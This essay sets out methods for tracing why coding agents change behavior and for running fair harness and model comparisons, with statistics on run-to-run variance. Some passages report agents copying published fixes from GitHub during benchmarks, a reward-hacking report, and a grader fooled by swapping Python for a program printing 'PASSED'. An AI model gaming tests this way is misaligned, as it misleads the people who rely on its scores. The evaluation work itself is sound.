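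A change in the weights can also stay hidden until a setting changes. Kaplan fine-tuned a small, 9-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan induced this change on purpose in a small model, so the effect sizes may not carry over to commercial models. But in principle, lowering the default reasoning effort could expose a change made to the weights months earlier.

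Faults in the infrastructure that serves a model can also change an agent's behavior. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes three from August and September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A misconfigured server corrupted output from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 for days at a time, and a compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to snowan's notes on *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, the routing was "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server tended to be sent there again. Two people with identical settings could therefore have consistently seen different behavior.

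Anthropic says its evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison's *A postmortem of three recent issues*). An agent that recovers still passes the task but may need more steps, so tracking tool calls as well as pass rates would be more likely to catch such a fault.

Some changes reach the harness from a server before they appear in any release. Vaughan (2026) reports that Codex's context limit for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 on July 13. A release on July 18 "corrected" the figure in the software, so someone comparing versions would date the change five days late.

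### Had ChatGPT got worse in 2023?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. In the first results, GPT-4 recognized 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers took this as proof that the model had declined.

But every number in the first test was prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test with 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so the critics concluded that both were guessing and only the guess had changed.

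Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 composites, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The critics, by contrast, had found the two versions equally bad. The results probably differ because the critics left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, and the March version could recognize numbers divisible by 2 or 5.

The coding results depended just as much on the test. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10% between the March and June versions, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. In an agent that answered questions from Wikipedia, the same update raised exact matches from 1.2% to 37.8%. One of the March failures was a correct answer in a format that the harness could not read. Whether GPT-4 scored better or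 worse after the update depended partly on what the surrounding software would accept.

Complaints alone can't settle such disputes. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more flaws. But he wrote that the 2026 complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems".

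### When a new model arrives with a retuned harness

Anthropic tunes Claude Code for each new model before release. For Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, it added the length limit, and the two shipped together on April 16. Claude Code also gives Opus 4.7 a higher default effort than other models. A user who switched from Opus 4.6 that day therefore changed the model, the prompt and the effort at once, and could not attribute a better or worse result to the model alone.

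The limit also applied to Opus 4.6, which allows a cleaner comparison. Comparing Opus 4.6 just before and just after April 16 shows the effect of the new harness release with the model held fixed. Comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 in that release, at the same effort, shows the difference between the models in that harness. If a developer gives the new prompt only to the new model, testers can't separate the model's effect from the prompt's this way unless they can override the prompt. Anthropic now plans to restrict model-specific changes to the model they target, which protects users of older models but will make this confound more common. To measure how much each of two simultaneous changes contributed, testers need to run both models with both prompts.

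### Finding the change

An investigator can work through such a case in five steps.

1. Date the change in behavior. Count the behavior in saved trajectories week by week, separately for each model, project and kind of session. Check whether the workload changed in the same week.
2. List everything else that changed, with dates. Anthropic's *Changelog* gives a date for each Claude Code version, but the list also needs server-side changes, edits to the users' own instruction files and new hooks. The version number may not settle a user's configuration. According to Agent Hypervisor, turning off telemetry in Claude Code also turned off its experiments, which changed how long the server kept a session's history in its cache.
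3. Strike out changes that came too late or never reached the affected users. A bug in resumed sessions can't explain trouble in new ones. If users of the plain API see the same decline, the cause is probably not in the harness.
4. Replay saved tasks on the old and new versions, with the files restored each time. Alternate between versions on the same day, so that a serving fault affects both. Include long and resumed sessions if that is how people work. An old harness installed today still calls today's model, so if both versions now misbehave on tasks that used to succeed, the cause probably lies with the provider or the environment.
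5. Starting from the new version, revert one change at a time. Then add the suspected change to the old version and see whether the problem appears.

For example, suppose the old version of an agent solves 62 of 80 saved tasks and the new one solves 44. Restoring only the old effort setting in the new version raises its total to 58, while restoring only the old prompt raises it to 45. The new effort setting therefore probably caused most of the drop, and applying it to the old version should lower that version's total by about 14. If the total barely changes, the new setting lowers performance only in combination with something else in the new version. Rerunning each version unchanged shows how many task outcomes could have changed by chance.

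The replay has to use the build that users have. After its investigation, Anthropic decided that more of its staff should use the public build of Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex team looked into similar complaints in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the team, 2025) reports shifts in behavior and several smaller faults, but no single large cause. The following January, a user traced one regression to a change in release builds shipped on October 1, according to johnzfitch's timeline in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. The regression may not have caused the earlier complaints, but it had gone unfixed for more than three months.

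### When the old model is gone

Providers withdraw old models. In 2023, OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months, according to AI as Normal Technology. Once a model is withdrawn, investigators can't run it in the new harness, but they can still run the new model in the old harness. If the old behavior returns, the harness change was enough to cause the problem with the new model. If it doesn't, the model change becomes a more likely cause, provided that the tasks and environment are the same. Investigators can also test the harness change with an open-weight model on their own server, as in the Qwen Code study, though the change may affect that model differently.

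If saved trajectories include the full prompts, the investigator can also give the new model each prompt where the old one chose to continue, and count how often the new one stops. This tests single decisions rather than whole tasks, and the history in each prompt comes from the old model. The test fails if the provider has withheld part of the prompt, such as hidden reasoning.

A replay that finds no difference should come with what Kaplan calls a bound, the largest change the test could have missed. If the model and harness changed together and neither old version is still available, the records may show that the agent got worse but can't show how much each change contributed. Providers often announce model withdrawals in advance, so a team can run its saved tasks on both the old and new models in the same harness before the deadline and keep the results.

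## Fixing and recording everything that is not being tested

A second team can repeat a comparison only if the first team recorded everything it kept the same. Papers often name the model and the benchmark but omit the harness version, the time limit or the machine's RAM, so the second team has to use its own defaults. Even a complete record goes out of date, because providers retire models and outside software changes.

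### A careful comparison that needed correcting

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether a model solves more tasks in the harness its developer builds for it than in a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent software and GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex. Both also ran in deepagents, a harness that works with many providers. Each model-harness pair attempted the same 80 tasks twice, and every attempt started in a fresh virtual machine with the same prompt and the same copy of the code. Sixty-one tasks came from private company code, and 19 came from programming contests, published after the models' training data ended.

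Neither native harness had a clear advantage. Opus solved 48.8% of the tasks in its native harness and 50.0% in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% and 54.4%. The 95% intervals for the difference, native minus deepagents, run from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so a real gap of several points is possible in either direction. The Opus average combines opposite results, with the native harness 9.0 points behind on company code and 23.7 points ahead on contest problems. Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the results, so the difference between the two task types needs a new test.

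The software cancelled each attempt after 20 minutes, and the grader then tested whatever code was there. Of the 81 attempts that ended this way, 22 had already produced a passing patch (a set of code changes). The first version of the paper, from August, described these timeouts as failures. With Opus, deepagents reached the limit in 32 of 160 attempts, and 11 of those 32 passed. The native harness reached it once. If those 11 counted as failures, deepagents would drop from 80 passes to 69, and the native harness would lead by almost 6 percentage points instead of trailing by about 1. A report therefore needs to give the time limit and the rule for scoring attempts that reach it.

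The August version also had the costs wrong. Providers cache the repeated part of a prompt and charge less for reading it again. Anthropic's interface leaves cached tokens out of its input count, while the library behind deepagents includes them. Arjmandi's software added the cached tokens in both cases, so it recorded a deepagents attempt with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them cached, as having 1,950. This double counting and a smaller pricing error overstated the costs of deepagents by a factor of roughly five to eight.

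Arjmandi could recalculate the costs because the raw usage for each turn had been saved. After the correction, a solved task with Opus cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in deepagents as in the native harness, and one with GPT-5.5 cost 1.2 times as much. But 58 attempts with Opus have no usage record, and their missing cost is large enough to change which harness is cheaper. Another team could not rerun the study exactly, since the tasks are private and the records do not identify which container image (the packaged files and software in which the agent worked) was used.

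### Which model answered

The name of a model family is too vague for a record. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could pass on links and access tokens unaltered and before they expired. GPT-5 succeeded in 70.7% of attempts, GPT-5.1 in 48.5% and GPT-5.2 in 74.8%.

An exact model name can also come to refer to a different model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and found that swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. DeepSeek has since retired one of those models, V4-Flash, and its name now refers to V4.1-Flash. In a harness called OpenCode, V4-Flash passed 19 of 45 hard tasks, and V4.1-Flash passed 27 in each of two runs. A team that updated OpenCode and retested it under the old model name could easily attribute that gain to the harness update.

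Before each batch of attempts, Arjmandi used a script to check which model name the provider returned. The script also prompted each model for the date its training data ended. DeepSeek's model gave three different dates, so a model's own answer is poor evidence of its identity.

For open-weight models, the choice of provider can also affect results. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, could by default serve differently quantized copies of a model under one name. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, which can change the model's output. The paper doesn't report how much this changes scores. Arjmandi sent all DeepSeek requests to one provider and turned off the automatic fallback to others, but the identity check at first tested OpenRouter's default route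 instead of the chosen provider.

The record should include both the reasoning effort requested and the effort actually applied. In Liu and Han's study, Claude Code requested "xhigh" effort from the Qwen models, but the software serving them ignored the request. Kapoor and colleagues note that "high" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens for the Anthropic models they ran, while OpenAI does not publish its budgets.

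A user of a hosted model can usually choose the model version, the effort label and sometimes the provider. The user cannot control:

- the serving software and hardware, or any text the provider adds to the prompt
- the amount of reasoning behind an effort label
- the speed of responses
- the date on which the provider retires the model.

Anthropic serves Claude on three hardware platforms, according to InfoQ, and users can't hold the platform fixed. Willison quotes the company's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. But *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that Anthropic's engineers have noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though they have not measured the effect. The probable cause is that responses slow down in heavy traffic. Both accounts can be true, since slower responses push more attempts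 past a time limit.

Testers should alternate between the two configurations and save the time and returned model name for every call. They can avoid most of these problems by running an open-weight model on their own server, as Liu and Han did with two Qwen models.

### Harness releases, prompts and limits

Popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, so a week-long experiment may use several versions unless the testers install one release and turn off automatic updates. They should also check the version recorded in every trajectory. Liu and Han did this and found that most of their Claude Code attempts were spread over releases 2.1.259 to 2.1.273.

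In OpenCode, as in Codex and Claude Code, the system prompt can depend on the model. OpenCode matches the model's name against a list of patterns, so the same weights under a new name could receive different instructions. Liu and Han confirmed that all their models got the default prompt. The benchmark's wording also affects behavior. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.1 withhold answers even when it had found the necessary information. Saving the full text of the first request records both the system prompt and the benchmark's instructions.

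Starting memory also needs to be fixed, by restoring the same saved copy, or an empty store, before each attempt. Session history can leak between attempts too. Arjmandi used a new session when a crash forced an attempt to start over, so that the new attempt could not inherit the failed one's history.

Step, time and token limits can have different effects in different harnesses. OpenCode capped each response at 32,000 tokens and did not prompt the model to continue when a response was cut off. With Qwen3.8-27B, 34 attempts ended at this cap, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code also had responses cut off, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at its cap. Recording only the number of tokens would leave out this difference.

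When testers can't give two harnesses the same limit, they can check whether the difference mattered. With Qwen3.8-27B on the hard tasks, Claude Code could run for 36,000 seconds but OpenCode for only 5,760. Liu and Han reran OpenCode with the longer limit, and it passed 32 of 89 attempts, up from 31. The shorter limit does not explain why OpenCode did worse.

Testers also need to log whether a limit ever took effect. Arjmandi tried cutting tool output at 30,000 bytes instead of 100,000 on 12 tasks and saw no clear effect on cost. But the logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each output, so nobody can tell whether any output exceeded 30,000 bytes.

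### The machine

Anthropic measured how much a container's computing resources can change a benchmark score. Its engineers ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest setting, in which the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the amount specified for the task.

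Extra resources, up to about three times the specified amount, mainly prevented crashes. The share of attempts lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the pass rate did not detectably change, because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the tasks became easier because agents could install large packages and run heavy tests.

A container's memory limit can produce what looks like a difference between models. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of Python libraries, and in a small container they run out of memory before writing any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and can pass. Both approaches work with more memory. An evaluator who tested only in the small container might conclude that the first group plans badly.

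The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the engineers ran 227 problems ten times each. Quintupling the memory raised the pass rate by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends specifying two amounts for each task: a guaranteed amount for the container and a higher limit at which the system kills it. It also advises doubting leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the setups are documented and matched. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources in version 4.0, and now allow eight hours for every task.

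Hardware differences between configurations are easy to overlook. In Arjmandi's study, the Codex configuration had 4 GB of RAM and the others had 8 GB. The paper discloses this difference but does not test its effect.

### Network access

Many coding benchmarks use real bugs whose fixes are already public. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, 312 of 439 attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models (71%) fetched the published fix from GitHub. The Claude models did so in 4 of 445 attempts. Of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap, but the scores no longer measured bug fixing alone. Liu and Han discarded those scores and blocked the network itself instead of relying on the prompt.

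The leak can distort a comparison between two models from the same developer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports tests at Cursor with and without access to the web and the repository's history. On SWE-bench Pro, removing access to both lowered Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0% but lowered the older Opus 4.6's score by less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, with both models at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with access and by 6.0 without it, so more than half of the apparent improvement depended on what the agent could look up.

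*SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a model that copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks it had passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them. The revised benchmark lets the agent connect only to the model and removes the fix from the repository's history.

Blocking the network can break a harness. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, so its search tools failed offline until Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without the program, OpenCode scored 11 points lower with one Qwen model, though 45 tasks are too few to rule out chance.

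Some tasks require agents to use live websites, which testers can't restore to an earlier state. Online Mind2Web, for instance, has agents apply filters on shopping sites. For these tasks, testers can run both configurations at the same time, record the dates and save the pages that each agent saw.

### The grader

Graders can be wrong about a large share of tasks. SWE-Bench Pro V2 reviewed all 731 public tasks in the original benchmark and repaired or removed 480. In 141 of these, the tests required something the instructions never stated. The instructions for one task were to use a folder's name. Two configurations correctly reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample".

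Another fault came from grading inside the container the agent had just used. A script that edits no source code but replaces the Python program with one that prints "PASSED" gets full marks. After the team blocked the network, some agents could no longer download a fix and instead altered stored copies of other software. Those changes did not appear in their patches. The revised benchmark applies each patch to a fresh container and grades it there.

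An agent's pass rate can also depend on which version of its work is graded. An agent may keep editing after it submits a patch, so its final files can differ from what it submitted. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), grading the submitted patch where there was one, instead of the final files, lowered one agent's pass rate by 3.4 to 6.1 points on three sets of tasks and raised it by 2.6 points on a fourth.

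Faults in the testing system can also look like failures by the agent. Arjmandi's first round of grading produced 85 errors because a disk was full. Earlier, 72 attempts in a row had failed because the study's OpenAI account ran out of credit. Arjmandi regraded the 85 and reran the 72. Records should list such cases separately from tasks the agent failed.

Correcting a benchmark makes old and new scores hard to compare. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order barely changed. The defects were therefore a bigger problem for comparing a new agent's score with an old published one than for ranking agents on the same version. Users can now tell from Terminal-Bench's version number how an update affects old scores. A change in the first number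 means running the agents again, a change in the second means regrading saved results, and a change in the third means the old scores still stand.

### One harness for all models, or the best for each

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard standardizes much of what surrounds the agent. Kapoor and colleagues built software that supplies the tasks, starts separate machines, applies each benchmark's grading, logs every model call and calculates costs. They used it to run nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. The software works with any harness that has a function that takes a task and returns an answer. Before the leaderboard, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same harness.

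The leaderboard still uses different harnesses for different benchmarks, though three benchmarks also share a general-purpose one. Standardization did not remove the need to read the logs, which showed that a customer-service harness had a data leak. Kapoor and colleagues excluded its results. Several harnesses also broke when OpenAI stopped accepting one setting for two of its models.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose that every score come with a description of its harness, including how it builds the model's context, handles tool calls and checks outputs. They argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks, but the case for disclosure does not depend on that. They would accept a comparison of models only if it used one specified harness throughout or varied the harness systematically. Some leaderboards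 already disclose part of this. Epoch AI, for example, lists both the model and the agent for each Terminal-Bench result.

Using one harness for every model removes an obvious confound. Zhang and colleagues object that any standard harness contains design choices that suit some models better than others. Results from *Pairing Matters* (2026) show how serious this can be:

| Model | Tasks solved in mini-SWE-agent (of 100) | Tasks solved in SWE-agent (of 100) |
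|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 57 | 22 |
| GLM-4.7-F | 49 | 51 |
| Devstral-S | 22 | 31 |

Qwen3-Coder comes first in one harness and last in the other. Giving each model its better harness produces scores of 57, 51 and 31, with Qwen3-Coder first. This comparison favors models for which someone has tried more harnesses or spent longer tuning one. It also overstates the results when testers choose the harness using the same tasks whose scores they report, because the better of two scores is partly luck.

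The right choice of harness depends on the claim. To show that one model is better than another, testers should run both in at least two fixed harnesses and report each result separately. If the models' ranking changes between harnesses, testers can't claim that either model is better in general. A company choosing an agent should compare the best configuration it can build around each model. It should spend equal time tuning each configuration and choose the harnesses using tasks that aren't in the final comparison.

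### A record sheet

Liu and Han's appendix is a good example for other teams because it lists each harness's version, effort, tools, context settings, limits and network access side by side. The sheet below does the same for an invented experiment on whether a to-do tool helps an agent finish its tasks. The testers ran the agent three times on each of 80 tasks with the tool and three times without it, for a total of 480 attempts.

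| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Having the to-do tool, rather than no such tool, raises this model's pass rate in this harness |
| Intended difference | The tool and the three lines of the system prompt that describe it |
| Model | Hosted open-weight model, version of October 14, 2026; returned name saved for every call |
| Provider | One provider, fallback off; 16-bit weights, according to the provider |
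| Effort and sampling | "High"; provider's default sampling |
| Harness | Release 3.2.1, automatic updates off; same version in all 480 trajectories |
| Prompts | Full first request saved for every attempt |
| Limits | 200 steps, 60 minutes, 32,000 tokens per response; harness asks the model to continue after a cut |
| Attempts that reached a limit | 9 with the tool, 14 without; graded on the files they left |
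| Container | Image fingerprint saved; 4 processor cores; 8 GB of memory guaranteed, killed at 24 GB |
| Network | Model only; repository history ends at the starting commit |
| Starting memory | Empty before every attempt |
| Tasks and grader | Private task set, version 2.1; final files graded in a fresh container; reference solutions pass and unchanged code fails |
| Dates and order | November 3 to 5, 2026; the two configurations alternate on each task |
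| Infrastructure faults | 4 provider errors, each rerun once; 12 attempts regraded after a disk filled up |
| Outside the testers' control | Provider's hardware, serving software, response speed and any text it adds to the prompt |
| Files kept | Trajectories, patches, grader logs, raw token counts for each call |

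## Rerunning the unchanged agent to measure chance variation

Two runs of the same configuration give different results even when testers control everything they can. Liu and Han ran GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code on 45 hard tasks, and it passed 22. They ran it again with nothing changed, and it passed 19. If they had edited the system prompt between the two runs, the edit would have seemed to lower the pass rate by almost 7 percentage points.

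As *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out, two runs of the unchanged agent can have nearly the same pass rate and still disagree on many tasks. Testers should therefore also count flips, the tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other.

### Why identical runs diverge

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, identical prompts often produce different text.

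The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions. The probabilities for one user's request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in these probabilities can change which one the software picks.

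In an agent, a token that differs between runs stays in the history and influences every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on the same bug in Django, a web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed. The runs may have diverged again at later steps, so the one word may not explain the whole difference in outcome. Runs normally diverge early. For one model in the same harness, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero.

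The model is only one source of variation. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, also list ambiguous instructions, tool errors, slow or rate-limited services, retry rules and loose scoring. Some tasks vary much more from run to run than others. Wang and colleagues ran every task in ContractBench, which includes expiring links and access tokens, three times at temperature zero. Eight of the 33 tasks produced most of the variation, while the other 25 were nearly deterministic. In those eight, success depended on how the agent timed its actions.

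### Ten runs of 500 tasks

Bjarnason's team ran three models in two harnesses, both at temperature zero and at each model's recommended temperature. Each of these twelve setups attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 trajectories in total. Within a setup, the best run beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, which measures how far single runs typically fall from their average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, two single runs of an unchanged agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. A 2-point gain between one run before a change and one run after it is therefore weak evidence that the change helped.

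Temperature zero did not make the scores more stable. The standard deviation rose in four of the six model-harness pairs and fell in none, though ten runs are too few to tell whether the rises are real. One agent, DeepSWE-preview in a minimal harness, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero. Testers who choose temperature zero for repeatability may therefore study a worse agent than the one people use, without reducing the variation.

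On many tasks, an unchanged agent may succeed in one run and fail in another. In a second harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that with five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. That leaves about 37% of tasks that it would solve in some attempts but not others. On those tasks, a single success or failure after a change is weak evidence of the change's effect.

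Variation between runs depends heavily on the benchmark. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a memory system at temperature zero on 1,540 questions, and the scores spanned only 0.84 points. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) evaluated one trained model twice on several benchmarks. Most scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points between the two runs, but the score on a 50-task benchmark differed by about 11.

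### Fifty-two runs of one task

A company may care more about one of its own jobs than about a benchmark. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studies a single job in depth. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and it tries to improve the predictions. The score is the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. The original program scores 0.7148.

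One experiment ran three harnesses with two models each, 52 times per pairing. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, while the averages of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095. Chance therefore affected a single run's result more than the choice of pairing did. If someone compared two harnesses with the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker harness would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

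Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091. With about 150 runs of each model, that gain is far too large to be chance. But it is only 0.87 of a standard deviation, so a team that ran each model once would see the smaller one score higher 28% of the time.

Retrying can also be mistaken for an improvement in the agent. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka kept whichever of three attempts scored best on a separate set of flights, the median score was 0.0081 higher than for a single attempt, almost as much as the larger model gained. A developer who tries a new harness three times, keeps the best result and compares it with one run of the old harness could credit the new harness with a gain that came from retrying.

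The standard deviation of 0.0107 excludes ten of the 312 runs because they broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores, and including them raises the standard deviation to 0.0133. These effect sizes also come from only one task. On flights from a later year, the larger model's advantage shrank to 0.44 standard deviations.

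### Variation from the grader

If a second run scores differently, the agent may have behaved differently or the grader may have judged the same behavior differently. Grading the same saved trajectories several times measures how much of the variation comes from the grader. In the flight study, retraining a delivered program changed its score by about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from the agents.

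A language model used as a judge is less consistent. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work with images and tools, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge. It measured both kinds of variation for two models, with three repeats each.

| Model under test | Standard deviation, agent rerun and judged again | Standard deviation, same trajectories judged again |
|---|---|---|
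| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

A full rerun includes fresh judging, so its variance (the square of the standard deviation) should be roughly the agent's variance plus the judge's. For GPT-5.4, subtracting the judge's variance from the total leaves a standard deviation of about 0.75 points for the agent, less than the judge's 0.95. For Kimi, the subtraction gives a negative number, which is impossible for a variance. Three runs are too few for this calculation. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

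Running a judge again also can't reveal its bias. When Ma and colleagues replaced Claude with a Qwen model as the judge, Claude 4.5 Opus's success rate rose from 48.8% to 58.5% on the same trajectories. The Qwen judge was especially lenient toward Qwen agents, so a tester who switched to a Qwen model and a Qwen judge together could mistake the judge's bias for an improvement in the agent. Testers need to compare the judge's decisions with human ones to find this bias.

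### What one pair of runs can detect

When two configurations attempt the same tasks, testers should compare them task by task. Give a task +1 if only the new configuration passes it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they agree. The difference in pass rate is the average of these numbers. If the change had no effect, +1 and −1 are equally likely, and the standard error (the typical chance error in the difference) is about

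$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{flip rate}}{\text{number of tasks}}}.$$

On their 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han found a median flip rate of 13% between reruns. The standard error is then √(0.13 ÷ 45), or 5.4 points. By the usual 5% standard, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true effect of that size would pass the test only half the time, because chance lowers the observed difference as often as it raises it. For testers to detect an effect four times in five, it must be about 2.8 standard errors.

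| Tasks, each run once per configuration | Standard error at a 13% flip rate | Difference detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5.4 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 10 points |
| 445 | 1.7 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 3 points |

Each team should measure its own flip rate. The median standard deviation in the 60,000-trajectory study implies a flip rate of about 22%, if tasks flip independently. With 500 tasks and one run per side, testers could then reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

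An ablation in *CausalOdyssey* (2026) happens to measure chance variation. The system diagnoses rare diseases using several agents in sequence, and the ablation removed the later agents one at a time. Those agents act after the diseases have been ranked, so removing them cannot affect the ranking. Accuracy still moved by 1 to 2.5 points, because each test ran the ranking agent again. Removing one of the later agents, the verifier, appeared to change the outcome for 57 of 624 patients, a flip rate of 9%. At that rate, the formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points, so changes of this size are unsurprising. A reader who didn't know the order of the steps could easily have concluded that the later agents affected accuracy.

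The standard test for paired results is McNemar's, which uses only the tasks where the two sides disagree. Suppose that, out of 445 tasks, a new harness alone passes 40 and the old one alone passes 18. With the formula that Mustahsan's team recommends,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|40-18|-1)^2}{40+18} \approx 7.6.$$

This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the 4.9-point gain is unlikely to be chance. On 45 tasks, 4 against 2 is nearly the same gain in points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 69% of the time. (With so few disagreements, testers should use the exact version of the test, as Liu and Han do.)

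Pairing reduces the standard error because models of similar ability tend to pass and fail the same questions, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains. If both harnesses in the example passed about 80% of the 445 tasks, treating their results as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 2.7 points instead of 1.7.

McNemar's test needs only one run per side, but *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that it doesn't measure how much a repeated run would differ. Chance flips in a task's outcome do enter the calculation, as disagreements in both directions, but one pair of runs can't show which disagreements would recur. A server fault during one run could also affect many tasks at once and look like a real difference. The study therefore repeated its main comparison twice with one of its two models.

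### How many runs a small difference needs

For repeated runs of one task, the calculation uses the standard deviation between runs. If each side, or arm, has *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is the standard deviation times √(2/n). Setting the difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{difference}}\right)^2.$$

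In the flight task, the standard deviation is 0.0107. Detecting a difference of 0.005 takes 15.7 × (0.0107 ÷ 0.005)², or about 72 runs per arm and 144 in total. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many runs. Using the same rule with 15.7 rounded to 16, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that detecting the effect of their model upgrade takes 21 runs per arm. Detecting the largest gap between two harnesses on a GLM model takes 39 runs with GLM-5.3 and 113 with GLM-5.3 Flash.

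The formula also works for whole benchmarks if each "run" is a pass over all the tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. On 500 tasks, 36 runs of two agents means 36,000 attempts. Few teams will pay for that, so most should either look for larger effects or admit that they can't detect small ones.

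Testers should choose the size of the difference they want to detect before seeing any results, based on what would matter in practice. The largest gap in a first batch of runs is probably larger than the true difference, partly by luck, so a study planned around it would have too few runs.

### Attempts are not tasks

Ten attempts at each of 50 tasks produce 500 results, but they contain less information than one attempt at each of 500 tasks. If an agent always passes a task, the tenth success adds almost nothing to what the first showed about other tasks.

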